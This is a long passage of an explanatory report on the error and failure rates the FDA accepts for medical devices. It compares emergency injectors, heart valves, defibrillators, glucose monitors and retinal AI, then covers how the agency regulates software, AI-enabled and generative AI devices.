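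The needle in that example only has to reach 99.99%, although the whole injector has to reach 99.999%. ISO asks for the same two figures in its November 2025 document, for products whose failure could cause death or permanent impairment. The figures can differ because ISO distinguishes how well each function performs from whether the patient gets the drug at all. A slightly inaccurate dose may still treat the patient, so it can be allowed more often than a complete failure to deliver the drug. The FDA's draft doesn't separate the two in this way.

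### The assumptions behind the calculation

The 95% confidence only covers bad luck in choosing which injectors to test. It doesn't cover the possibility that the maker's assumptions are wrong.

In the trigger-force example, the maker has to assume that the bell curve holds five standard deviations from the mean, where the maker has no data. The highest of 60 measurements is usually less than three standard deviations above the mean. Young's own example depends much less on this assumption. He calculates from measurements of 20 milk containers, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of all containers hold 0.961 liters or more. The emptiest container in the sample held 0.968 liters, so the calculation barely goes beyond the data.

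A small error in the assumed shape of the curve can greatly change an injector's estimated failure rate. If the forces follow a normal distribution and the limit is 5.07 standard deviations from the true mean, about one injector in five million will exceed it. If they instead follow a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with slightly more extreme values, about one in 10,000 will exceed the same limit, which is ten times the FDA's target rate. The two curves are so similar near the middle that a test of 60 injectors would often fail to distinguish them.

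A maker can avoid assuming a bell curve by using a method from ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data*, the standard that the FDA cites for tolerance intervals. The method works for any continuous distribution. But to show 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence against a single limit, the maker needs at least 299,572 measurements, the same number as in the zero-failure test.

In the Zimhi letter, the FDA found that Adamis hadn't substantiated the link between its "process capability index" and its failure rates. The index measures the distance from the mean to the nearest limit in units of three standard deviations. Without evidence about the shape of the distribution, a wide margin isn't enough to determine how often a product will fail.

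The maker also has to know what physically causes the failures. Measuring trigger force works well if injectors fail because friction varies a little from one to the next, but it will probably miss a rare defect, such as a burr that jams the spring in one injector in 10,000. A sample of 60 has only a 0.6% chance of including such an injector, and measuring sound ones wouldn't reveal the defect.

 

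The deformed part in Meridian's EpiPens was a rare defect of this kind. To control it, a maker has to include it in the fault tree and keep bad parts out of finished injectors.

Finally, the factory has to keep making the same product. Testing sixty injectors from this spring reveals little about next year's if a mould wears down in the meantime. Motruk and Blazei describe how moulds can also distort the statistics. Parts from two moulds often differ slightly, even when both sets are acceptable. If the factory never mixes them but the maker pools their measurements, the standard deviation comes out too large, and a good injector may appear to fail. Sampling only one mould is more dangerous, because the maker could underestimate how much its injectors vary.

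### Ageing, drops and temperature

An injector may spend a year in a handbag or a hot car before anyone needs it, so the FDA recommends "preconditioning" injectors before testing, which means exposing them to the stresses they are likely to meet. These include shipping, ageing, vibration, drops, extreme and changing temperatures, air pressure, dust and the position in which the injector is stored.

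Combined stresses can matter as much as individual ones. A plastic case might survive a drop when new but crack if dropped after two years of ageing. ISO says makers should take extra measures for its highest reliability level, and gives the example of testing under several conditions, either one after another or at once.

Makers can speed up ageing with heat, but they have to know how much faster each part ages. In a NIST example, engineers raise the temperature from 25°C to 125°C. The effect depends on the activation energy, roughly the energy needed to start the chemical or physical process behind the failure. At one plausible value the process runs 133 times faster, and at double that value, 17,597 times faster. A week at 125°C could therefore represent about two and a half years at 25°C or more than three centuries.

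NIST warns that one acceleration factor is unlikely to fit more than one type of failure. Heat might age a rubber seal quickly while hardly affecting a steel spring. The FDA wants data showing that the accelerated test accurately models how the injector ages. It also wants results from several points in time to reveal any trend, and enough injectors tested at the last point to support the reliability figure.

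### Failed tests and design changes

When an injector fails a test, the FDA wants the maker to find the root cause and trace it to the fault tree. If the cause is new, the maker may have to add it to the tree and repeat the test.

A maker can't keep repeating the test until its device passes. An injector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing one zero-failure test, but nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two. With enough attempts, it would almost certainly pass. A new test is easier to justify if the maker has found and fixed the fault, because the fixed injector is a different product.

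Makers continue to check reliability once the injector is on sale. The FDA suggests that they set limits on how many parts they can reject before they must investigate, and explain how they will sample each batch before release. It also suggests that they decide in advance when to open or scan an injector that a customer returns. Meridian left most of its failed EpiPens intact, so it couldn't compare their parts with the design.

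Design changes can invalidate the original demonstration. Suppose a maker switches to a cheaper spring. The new springs might be just as strong on average but have a higher standard deviation, which could push the trigger force past its limit. They might also rust, which would add a branch to the fault tree. The FDA wants the maker to check each change to the design or the manufacturing process against the existing analysis. If the change affects a basic event or an essential specification, or creates a new risk, the maker should update the reliability report with new data.

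## What error rates has the FDA accepted for other devices?

The FDA has accepted far higher error rates for other devices than the one in 100,000 it recommends for emergency injectors. In 2017 it approved a heart valve whose recipients had major bleeding at a rate of 2.5% a year. In 2018 it authorized an AI system that misses about one in eight cases of the eye disease it looks for. It tightened its review of defibrillators, which people also use in life-threatening emergencies, but did not set a failure rate for them.

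### Replacement heart valves

An artificial heart valve can clot, leak around its edges or become infected, and patients who take drugs to prevent clots may bleed. These complications can happen at any time, so researchers count them per patient-year of follow-up. If 400 patients are each followed for two years and eight infections occur, the rate is 1% a year. The calculation leaves out the first month after surgery and assumes that the risk stays constant afterward.

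*The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023) reports that in 1993 the FDA proposed that makers test new valves in randomized trials. The device makers' trade association wanted instead to compare each new valve's complication rates with benchmarks from published studies, which it called "objective performance criteria". According to the trade publication Medtech Insight, the association argued that this would maintain "a high standard of clinical science". The FDA adopted the idea in its 1994 guidance. It took the benchmarks from studies covering more than 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years, and from earlier premarket approval (PMA) applications.

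To pass, a maker had to show that each complication was significantly less common than twice the benchmark. The researchers who proposed this rule called it "arbitrary", but the factor of two keeps the trial to a manageable size. The limit has to be above the benchmark because no trial can show that an average valve is better than average. The closer the limit is to the benchmark, the longer the trial has to be.

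For a complication with a benchmark of 1.2% a year, the limit is twice that, or 2.4%. The test requires about 800 valve-years of follow-up to give a valve at the limit a 5% chance of passing and an average valve an 80% chance. Over those 800 valve-years, a valve at the limit would cause about 19 complications and an average valve about 10. If the FDA passed valves with 12 or fewer complications, a valve at the limit would pass about 6% of the time and an average one about 83%. With a limit of 1.5 times the benchmark, a similar test would require about 2,700 valve-years.

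Even 800 valve-years are too few to assess rare complications. The limit for clotted valves was 0.4% a year, and a maker could show that its valve was below this only if no valve clotted during the trial. An average valve, with a rate of 0.2% a year, had only a 20% chance of getting through the trial without a clot.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) for the Avalus, a Medtronic valve made from cow tissue, shows how the agency uses these criteria. In 834 patient-years of follow-up after the first month, there were 11 heart infections, a rate of 1.3% a year. The upper 95% confidence bound was 2.11%, below the 2.4% limit. But major bleeding occurred at 2.5% a year, above the 1.8% limit. The FDA approved the valve anyway, because all the patients who bled were taking drugs to prevent clots and the data didn't indicate that the valve was directly responsible.

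Medtronic also had to sterilize the Avalus, and it validated that process to at most a one-in-a-million chance that a microbe survives on a valve. This is thousands of times stricter than the limit for heart infections. A maker can control its sterilizing process but not the bacteria that enter a patient's blood years later.

The FDA doesn't always ask for 800 valve-years. In October 2025, it approved an Edwards heart valve for the tricuspid position using the health records of 204 patients with 331 patient-years of follow-up. The valve was identical to one it had already approved for the mitral position. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), 26.5% of the patients died within a year, but many had been very ill before surgery, and nearly half had an active heart infection.

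### Automated external defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyzes the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and, if the rhythm calls for a shock, delivers one or prompts the user to do so. Like an emergency injector, it may sit unused for years and then have to work for a bystander with no medical training.

Between January 2005 and September 2014, the FDA received about 72,000 reports of automated external defibrillator (AED) failures, and makers carried out 111 recalls affecting more than two million devices, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2015). At the time, AEDs reached the market through 510(k) clearance. Concerned about these safety and reliability problems, the FDA ordered makers in January 2015 to apply for premarket approval instead, according to ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016).

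Some commenters objected that the FDA hadn't shown how often AEDs fail. In its 2015 order, the FDA conceded that it typically doesn't know how many devices are in distribution, and said that its analysis of the reports "was not aimed at developing specific failure rates". Two commenters said that most of the reports came from self-tests, in which an AED detects its own fault before anyone needs it. The FDA agreed that many of these faults don't indicate poor quality, but said that some reveal design or manufacturing problems that could leave another AED unusable in an emergency.

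The FDA responded by using premarket approval to examine makers' factories and design changes more closely. Under 510(k) clearance, makers hadn't had to report many of the changes that later led to recalls. The FDA said it might have prevented those recalls by reviewing the changes in advance.

Commenters also warned that the order would raise prices and make AEDs scarcer. The FDA disagreed because it thought many makers already had the data they needed. It still gave them 18 months to apply for approval of AEDs already on sale, and five years for essential accessories such as batteries and electrode pads.

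### Continuous glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor measures a person's glucose every few minutes. An "integrated" monitor can send its readings to other devices, including ones that dose insulin automatically. If a reading is falsely high, the patient may get too much insulin.

For these monitors, the FDA wrote accuracy requirements into a regulation, section 862.1355 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022) gives the full text. In a clinical study, the maker compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For adults, it must show with 95% confidence that the share of accurate readings exceeds these levels:

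| Monitor's reading | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% within 15 mg/dL | 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| All readings | 87% within 20% | None given |

The FDA allows fewer large errors than small ones. In the middle glucose range, almost 30% of a monitor's readings can be off by more than 15%, but fewer than 1% can be off by more than 40%. The FDA also requires that no more than 1% of readings show glucose clearly rising when it is falling fast, or clearly falling when it is rising fast.

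The regulation doesn't allow any of the worst errors. The laboratory value must never be above 180 when the monitor reads below 70, or below 70 when the monitor reads above 180. But a study with no such errors doesn't prove that they never happen. If it included 3,000 low readings, it would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 1,000 low readings are this wrong. Even that assumes the readings are independent, and readings from the same faulty sensor probably aren't.

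These percentages are legally binding, unlike the injector figure. A new monitor that fails to meet them doesn't qualify for class II and would need premarket approval.

### IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR is an AI system for detecting this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs taken at a primary care office. Its output is a recommendation to the doctor either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months, and no specialist has to look at the photographs.

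The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo process. The agency placed the system in class II under a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*.

The company had tested it on about 900 people with diabetes, 198 of whom had "more than mild" retinopathy. The goals, set before the trial began, were to detect more than 85% of the people with that level of disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity).

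IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2%, so it missed roughly 25 of the 198 participants who had the disease. Its specificity was 90.7%, so it would send about one in 11 people without the disease to a specialist unnecessarily. It also produced no usable result for about 4% of participants.

The measured sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The true miss rate could therefore have been from about one in 11 to more than one in six. So the trial didn't show with 95% confidence that the system was better than its goal, whereas an injector test must show that its goal is met with that level of confidence.

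Later systems have had similar results. According to *IDx-DR v2.3* by Innolitics, a consulting firm that summarizes FDA clearances, the FDA cleared a new version in June 2022 with a sensitivity of 87.69%. Its maker had measured this by running the new version on data from 850 participants in the original trial. Innolitics also describes another AI system for the same disease. That system's maker enrolled 531 people, and the main analysis included only 57 with the disease, so each additional missed case would have lowered the measured sensitivity by almost two percentage points. The FDA cleared the system even though its specificity fell slightly short of the goal when it used two photographs per eye. The maker argued that a false alarm doesn't cause anyone's disease to go unnoticed.

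### The accepted levels compared

| Device and route | What counts as a failure | Unit | Accepted level | Comparator | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart valve (PMA) | A complication, such as infection | Patient-year | Twice the benchmark, e.g. 2.4% for infection in the criteria used for Avalus | Earlier valves | Guidance and an ISO standard, which the FDA can set aside |
| AED (510(k), then PMA) | The device isn't ready or doesn't work | None set | None set | None set | Binding order to apply for PMA |
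| Glucose monitor (De Novo, then 510(k)) | A reading too far from the true value | Reading | Up to 30% for small errors, 1–2% for large ones | Laboratory measurement | Binding regulation |
| IDx-DR (De Novo) | A missed case | Person with the disease | Goal of under 15%; 12.8% observed | Patients who often skip eye exams | Goal for one trial |
| Emergency injector (drug or biologic application) | The drug isn't delivered as intended | Injection | 1 in 100,000 | What recent injectors achieved | Draft guidance |

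These levels are hard to rank by strictness because their units differ. A complication rate of 1.2% a year looks much worse than one failure in 100,000. But the FDA's summary for the Avalus equates 200 million openings and closings with five years of use, or 40 million a year, so a rate of 1.2% a year is about one complication in 3.3 billion heartbeats. Both ways of counting are valid, but a patient choosing a valve cares about the risk per year.

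### Why the accepted levels differ

IDx-DR and the injector are easier to compare because each performs a single task for each patient. The accepted miss rate for IDx-DR is still more than 10,000 times the injector's failure rate.

Much of the difference comes from what happens after a failure. If an injector fails during a severe allergic reaction, the patient may die within minutes. If IDx-DR misses a case of retinopathy, the patient goes longer without treatment and may lose some sight that a doctor could have saved, but the disease usually progresses over months or years.

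That leaves time for someone to catch the mistake. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) notes that a patient with a negative result should come back in 12 months. Some patients won't come back. If the system's errors were independent from year to year, it would miss the same patient twice in only about 1 in 61 cases. They probably aren't independent, since whatever made the damage hard to see may still be there a year later, though the damage may also have become more obvious.

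The alternative to IDx-DR is also often no examination. About half of patients with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, an FDA official said in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. If half of 1,000 people with retinopathy see an eye doctor, and the doctors miss nothing, 500 find out that they have it. If all 1,000 get a usable result from IDx-DR instead, about 872 find out. But if IDx-DR only replaced the eye doctor for the 500 who were already going, about 436 would. So whether IDx-DR finds more cases than eye doctors do, at the same miss rate, depends on how many people it tests who would otherwise go unexamined.

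Finally, the FDA can only ask for what someone can build and test. To show 99.999% sensitivity with 95% confidence by counting misses, the company would have had to test about 300,000 people with retinopathy and miss none. About one participant in four had the disease, so the trial would have needed over a million people.

The harm a failure causes can't be the only thing that decides whether the FDA sets a figure, because a failed AED is at least as deadly as a failed injector, yet the FDA set no figure for AEDs. Unlike a single-use injector, an AED can test itself, and its owner can replace a dead battery. That may make a very low failure rate at the moment of use less important for AEDs, but it doesn't explain why the FDA set no number at all.

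### Whether the levels only record what makers could achieve

A skeptic could say that the FDA accepts whatever error rates manufacturers can already achieve, with little regard for the consequences of errors or for comparators.

The heart valve criteria support this view. They began as averages of published results, which the makers' association proposed using in place of randomized trials. Grunkemeier describes how an ISO task force later reviewed newer studies and lowered all the benchmarks. *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* (Rösler, Lucchese and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2015 edition of the standard limits infections of an aortic valve to 1.0% a year, down from 2.4%. The Avalus, at 1.3%, met the old limit but would have exceeded the new one. The limit fell because results from valves and surgery had improved,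 not because heart infections had become more dangerous.

ISO also relaxed its standard of proof, so a new valve's observed complication rate now has to be below the limit, but not statistically significantly below it. The limit for a clotted aortic valve is now 0.08% a year, so a valve with even one clot in 800 valve-years fails. But a valve whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 53% chance of having no clots in that time, so passing is weak evidence that a valve's true rate is below the limit.

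The glucose monitor rules have a similar origin. The FDA set them when it authorized the first monitor of this type, the Dexcom G6, so it already had one company's results. The injector figure is also based partly on what makers had already achieved.

The AED order is harder for the skeptic to explain. The FDA decided that what the industry was achieving wasn't good enough, over the objections of some commenters. The agency also rejected the birth control implant that fractured in a few women, because safe alternatives existed. If the FDA only recorded what makers could achieve, it would have had no reason to do either.

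A benchmark that comes from the industry can still protect patients. By 2023, according to Grunkemeier, only one approved heart valve had left the market because of complications after surgery. Its maker had obtained approval through a supplement to an earlier application, so the valve wasn't tested against the criteria, and a later analysis found that it would have failed. This suggests that the criteria can identify a bad valve, though one case can't show how many good valves they kept out.

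The skeptic is therefore mostly right that accepted error rates depend on what makers can achieve, but wrong about why the FDA accepts them. Whether a device with a given error rate is worth having depends on the harm a failure would do and on the alternatives. If retinal AI systems improved to 99% sensitivity, the FDA could raise its goal even though a missed case would do no more harm than before.

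## How does the FDA judge software and AI?

The FDA asks makers of ordinary medical software how much harm a failure could do, not how often the program will fail, and wants more documentation when the harm could be serious. For AI-enabled devices it also looks at measured accuracy, usually alongside that of an older device. The agency has never set a general limit on AI errors, and it didn't propose one in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

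### Faults in every copy

An injector may fail because its spring is weaker than most or its needle has a burr. The next injector off the line is probably fine, so it makes sense to talk about the share that fail. Software doesn't wear out, and all copies of a program are identical, so a mistake in the code is in every copy.

Suppose a programmer's mistake makes an infusion pump deliver ten times the intended dose whenever a nurse corrects the dose while an alarm is sounding. If the maker has sold 100,000 pumps, they all have the fault. Testing a thousand pumps by pressing the same buttons on each reveals no more than testing one.

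How often the pump fails depends on how often nurses correct a dose during an alarm. They might do so once in a million infusions on a quiet ward and once in a thousand in intensive care. The maker could estimate the failure rate by testing the pump on a realistic mix of situations, but the estimate would be wrong for any hospital with a different mix. And a maker that knew about the fault would fix it rather than estimate its probability. This is why ISO counts software failures among the risks whose probability is hard to know.

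### Assuming that the software will fail

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing medical device software. If a hazard could arise because the software doesn't behave as specified, the original 2006 edition requires the maker to assume that the probability of that failure is 100%. It then assigns the software to a class according to the possible harm. Class A software can't injure anyone, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. The higher classes require more work, such as detailed design documents and separate tests of the program's parts.

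Assuming that pump software fails during every infusion prevents a maker from arguing that its software needs less care because a failure is unlikely, when it has no good way to support that claim. The assumption is not an estimate of how often the software actually fails.

A 2015 amendment kept the assumption but let makers count more safeguards. In the 2006 edition, a hardware safeguard could lower the software's class by one level. Under the amendment, a maker can count any safeguard outside the software, including an independent program or a hospital procedure, and can use class A if the remaining risk is acceptable.

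Suppose the pump also has a mechanical valve that limits the flow to a safe rate, and the valve fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. With the software's failure probability set to 1, the probability of an overdose is 1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. The maker can claim only the valve's reliability, which engineers can test much as they test an injector's spring. Careful programming may well make overdoses rarer than 1 in 10,000, but the maker can't include that reduction in the calculation.

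The FDA followed similar reasoning in its 2005 guidance on software in medical devices, which recommended that makers assume a software failure will happen and base their risk estimate on how severe it would be. The guidance had three "levels of concern", and the more serious the possible injury, the more documents the FDA wanted.

In June 2023 the FDA replaced these with two levels of documentation. A maker should provide "enhanced" documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a "probable risk" of death or serious injury, and "basic" documentation otherwise. The FDA doesn't give a number for "probable", whereas ISO does in its bands. The term covers reasonably foreseeable risks, which makers should assess before counting any safeguards. The pump would therefore need enhanced documentation even with its valve.

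Basic documentation includes a risk analysis, a list of what the software must do, and the results of testing the whole system. Enhanced documentation adds the detailed design and tests of the individual parts. At both levels, the maker lists the bugs it knows about but hasn't fixed, and explains how they affect safety. Software can therefore be sold with known bugs if the maker shows they are harmless enough.

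For software, the closest equivalent to the injector's 99.999% is a set of rules on how carefully the maker works, which become stricter as the possible harm grows. The FDA avoids relying on a figure that nobody can check, but it also learns less about the product's reliability, because two companies could follow the same process and produce programs with very different numbers of bugs.

### Bugs and wrong answers

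The FDA applies different standards to two kinds of software error. It tells makers to assume their software will fail, which covers cases where a program departs from its specification. IDx-DR, the retinal AI system, would fail this way if it attached one patient's result to another patient's record. But the program can also run exactly as its developers intended and still miss a case because the damage is hard to see in the photograph. IDx-DR makes errors of this second kind often enough for researchers to count them in an ordinary trial, and the FDA accepted it on the basis of a measured sensitivity of 87.2%.

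This distinction works less well for AI than for other software. An engineer can specify what a pump should do in response to each command, but nobody can write down the right answer for every possible photograph. When an AI system misreads a photograph, it may be impossible to tell whether the system has a bug or has reached the limits of its method.

AI errors can also be systematic, like software bugs. If a retinal AI system does badly with photographs from one type of camera, it will do badly in every clinic that uses that camera. A trial with few such clinics could show good average performance without revealing the problem.

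### How AI-enabled devices reach the market

The FDA authorized its first AI-enabled device in 1995. By June 2026, it had authorized roughly 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service. Later that year, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total was more than 1,500.

Over 96% of AI-enabled devices went through 510(k) clearance, according to the American Hospital Association, as reported by the trade magazine 24x7. If that was true of the 1,357 devices authorized by early December 2025, at most about 54 came through the De Novo process and premarket approval combined, so the FDA has seldom used premarket approval for AI.

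In a 510(k) review, the older device largely determines what error rate is acceptable. If a retinal AI system already on sale finds 87% of cases, reviewers will compare a new one with that figure, whether or not 87% was a good standard. Small losses could also add up. A system that finds 86% might count as equivalent to one that finds 87%, and then serve as the comparison for one that finds 85%.

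A lot of health software never reaches the FDA. Congress has excluded several kinds from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, general wellness apps, and some software that advises professionals who can check the basis for its advice. In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness recommendations, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA. Consumer chatbots are also outside the agency's oversight, even though many people ask them about their health. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies don't want to go first and are keeping to unregulated uses until the FDA clarifies what it will require.

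### Evidence from clinical trials

For most authorized AI devices, public evidence of how their errors affect patients is hard to find. Lunde (2026, PLOS Digital Health) searched a US trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of the 1,357 devices authorized by December 5, 2025. The devices came from the FDA's list and the American College of Radiology's catalogue.

| What the search found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
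|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

Sixty-two percent of the studies were observational, and many had small, homogeneous patient groups. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a review system that relies on comparisons with older devices.

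The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested. A search like this can miss a trial listed in another country's registry or under a different product name. Makers also send the FDA test results they never publish. And a device can have a good trial without being one of the three in the last row. IDx-DR's trial, for example, measured whether the system detected eye disease, not whether fewer people went blind.

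For some devices, accuracy may be enough. If doctors already know that treating a disease early saves people's sight, a system that finds more cases will probably do good, provided the patients then get treated. But Lunde's count is a problem for anyone trying to set an acceptable error rate, because the FDA is supposed to weigh errors against benefits, and a trial that measures only accuracy shows how many cases a system misses but not how much harm results.

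### Planned changes

The FDA's system assumes that a device will stay largely the same after review, but developers often want to retrain or update an AI model. A new submission for every update would be slow, but without review, patients might get a worse product than the one the FDA assessed.

The FDA lets a maker plan for later changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will assess each one. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The founder of the consulting firm Innolitics compared this to the common programming method of writing tests before code, except that "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

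The FDA first proposed these plans for AI in 2019 and began accepting them as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them in 2022. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

Suppose the maker of a retinal AI system wants to retrain it on photographs from a new camera. In its plan, the maker might commit to testing each new version on 1,000 photographs and releasing it only if sensitivity is at least 87%. This is a firm limit on errors, but the maker proposes it, and it applies to only one product. The limit can also become easier to meet over time. If the maker tests 20 versions on the same photographs and releases the one with the best score, some of the apparent improvement will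 be luck, just as an injector maker can pass a test by luck if it keeps repeating it.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is harder to test than a system that gives one of two answers. A user can type anything, and the same question can produce different replies. On August 18, 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for advice on how to review such products. The paper is not draft or final guidance, and the FDA took no position on whether it would need new legal powers.

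The FDA's proposal has two axes. One is how independently the software acts. At the low end, it gives information without recommending anything, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Further up, it directs the user towards an action, then takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples:

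| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the user | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A maker can't lower its product's risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to advice that plainly tells the patient what to do. The FDA might treat software for patients as riskier than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to notice a mistake. It also wants makers to consider both false alarms and missed problems. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would still do harm.

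*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), an article on a law firm's blog, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is only partial. More independence means that fewer people check the output, so a given error is more likely to hurt someone, but it doesn't affect how often the software makes errors. Suppose a program gives dangerous advice once in 100 uses, and a supervising doctor catches nine out of ten of these errors. One use in 1,000 then leads to dangerous treatment, compared with one in 100 if the program acts alone. The FDA's axes reflect that tenfold difference, but a second program that erred once in 10,000 uses would have the same place on the grid as the first.

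The error rate would have to come in through testing, and the FDA suggests testing these products somewhat as medicine tests doctors. A medical school can't examine a student on every case the student will ever see, so it samples knowledge and skills and then supervises the student's work. Similarly, a maker would first put its device through a large set of artificial cases. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including these:

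- whether the device recognizes an emergency quickly enough, without raising too many false alarms
- whether it stays within its intended use when users try to manipulate it, without refusing reasonable requests
- whether it admits uncertainty
- whether it calculates doses correctly for patients with different weights or kidney function
- whether it gives consistent answers when someone repeats or rephrases a question
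- whether, if it can act, it stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The maker would then check the device in more realistic conditions. The least demanding option is to run it on old patient records. The maker could also run the device alongside real care with the outputs hidden from doctors, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which the FDA says not every device would need.

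All this would apply to the finished product, not to the general-purpose AI model inside it. According to Innolitics, the FDA restates that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The same model could therefore need only light testing in an app that explains skin rashes but much heavier testing in one that adjusts insulin. The model's developer could send the FDA confidential information about it, but would not have to. The FDA also asks what should happen when the developer updates the model, since an update could change a medical device without the device maker doing anything.

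### Comparison with a clinician

The nearest thing to an acceptable error rate in the FDA's discussion paper is a comparison with doctors. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests judging many generative AI devices against "a panel of qualified clinicians" whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or against "a median clinician in practice". The test might then be whether the device does as well as the panel or the median clinician on the same task.

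If the panel's consensus counts as the right answer, no device can do better than the panel, and the FDA still has to decide how much disagreement to allow. If the device is compared with the median clinician instead, that clinician's error rate becomes the limit. For example, a device that misses 4% of emergencies in a set of test cases passes if the median clinician misses 5%.

That device might fail if compared with specialists, who could miss only 2%. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA itself raises this problem and also notes that the right comparison may be between a doctor alone and a doctor using the device. As with IDx-DR, a device that is slightly worse than a median doctor could still help someone who can't see a doctor.

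A device and a doctor with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug may harm some of their own patients, but a colleague will often know better. An AI device that makes the same mistake can repeat it wherever it is used, and asking another copy for a second opinion won't help much.

The FDA hasn't set numerical requirements. Covington points out that the agency doesn't describe how much scrutiny it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three device classes. Lenz adds that the FDA doesn't explain how makers should derive pass marks for products with such varied outputs, a question Lenz thinks arguably should have come first. The FDA also asks for advice on how many cases a study should include. Without a sample size and a pass mark, the FDA can't yet use "as good as a median clinician" to pass or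 fail a device.

### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices if makers monitor them more closely once they are in use. Makers could periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version of the product and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm is paid to help companies get such products through FDA review, so it has an interest in cheaper premarket evidence. Its argument still has some force, because software can record every use. The maker of a medical chatbot can count its conversations, whereas nobody knew how many times people had tried to use an EpiPen.

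Counting the mistakes is harder. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one out of 10,000. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 random conversations a month, they would find a dangerous one about every ten months, and by then around 1,000 would have occurred. This kind of monitoring works well for common errors or gradual decline. For rare and serious errors, it can't replace evidence from before the launch unless the maker has a way to pick out suspicious conversations.

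Lenz also doubts that the FDA will follow through. The agency's benefit-risk guidance already allows this trade, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to make it.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA has begun trying something similar in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Companies in the pilot can offer patients certain digital devices for uses the FDA has not yet authorized. In return, they collect data on how patients do. The devices must be part of care under a new Medicare payment program for chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression.

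In its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices, the FDA exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning it chooses not to enforce certain rules. These can include the requirement for authorization and, in some cases, the rules on informed consent and ethics review, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot is open only to US manufacturers whose devices are used with a clinician's supervision and don't present a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and expects them to apply for authorization eventually.

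Dexcom was the first company to join the FDA's digital device pilot, in July 2026. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Cadence has a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, and SonderMind is developing an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety. Limbic is developing an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioral therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.

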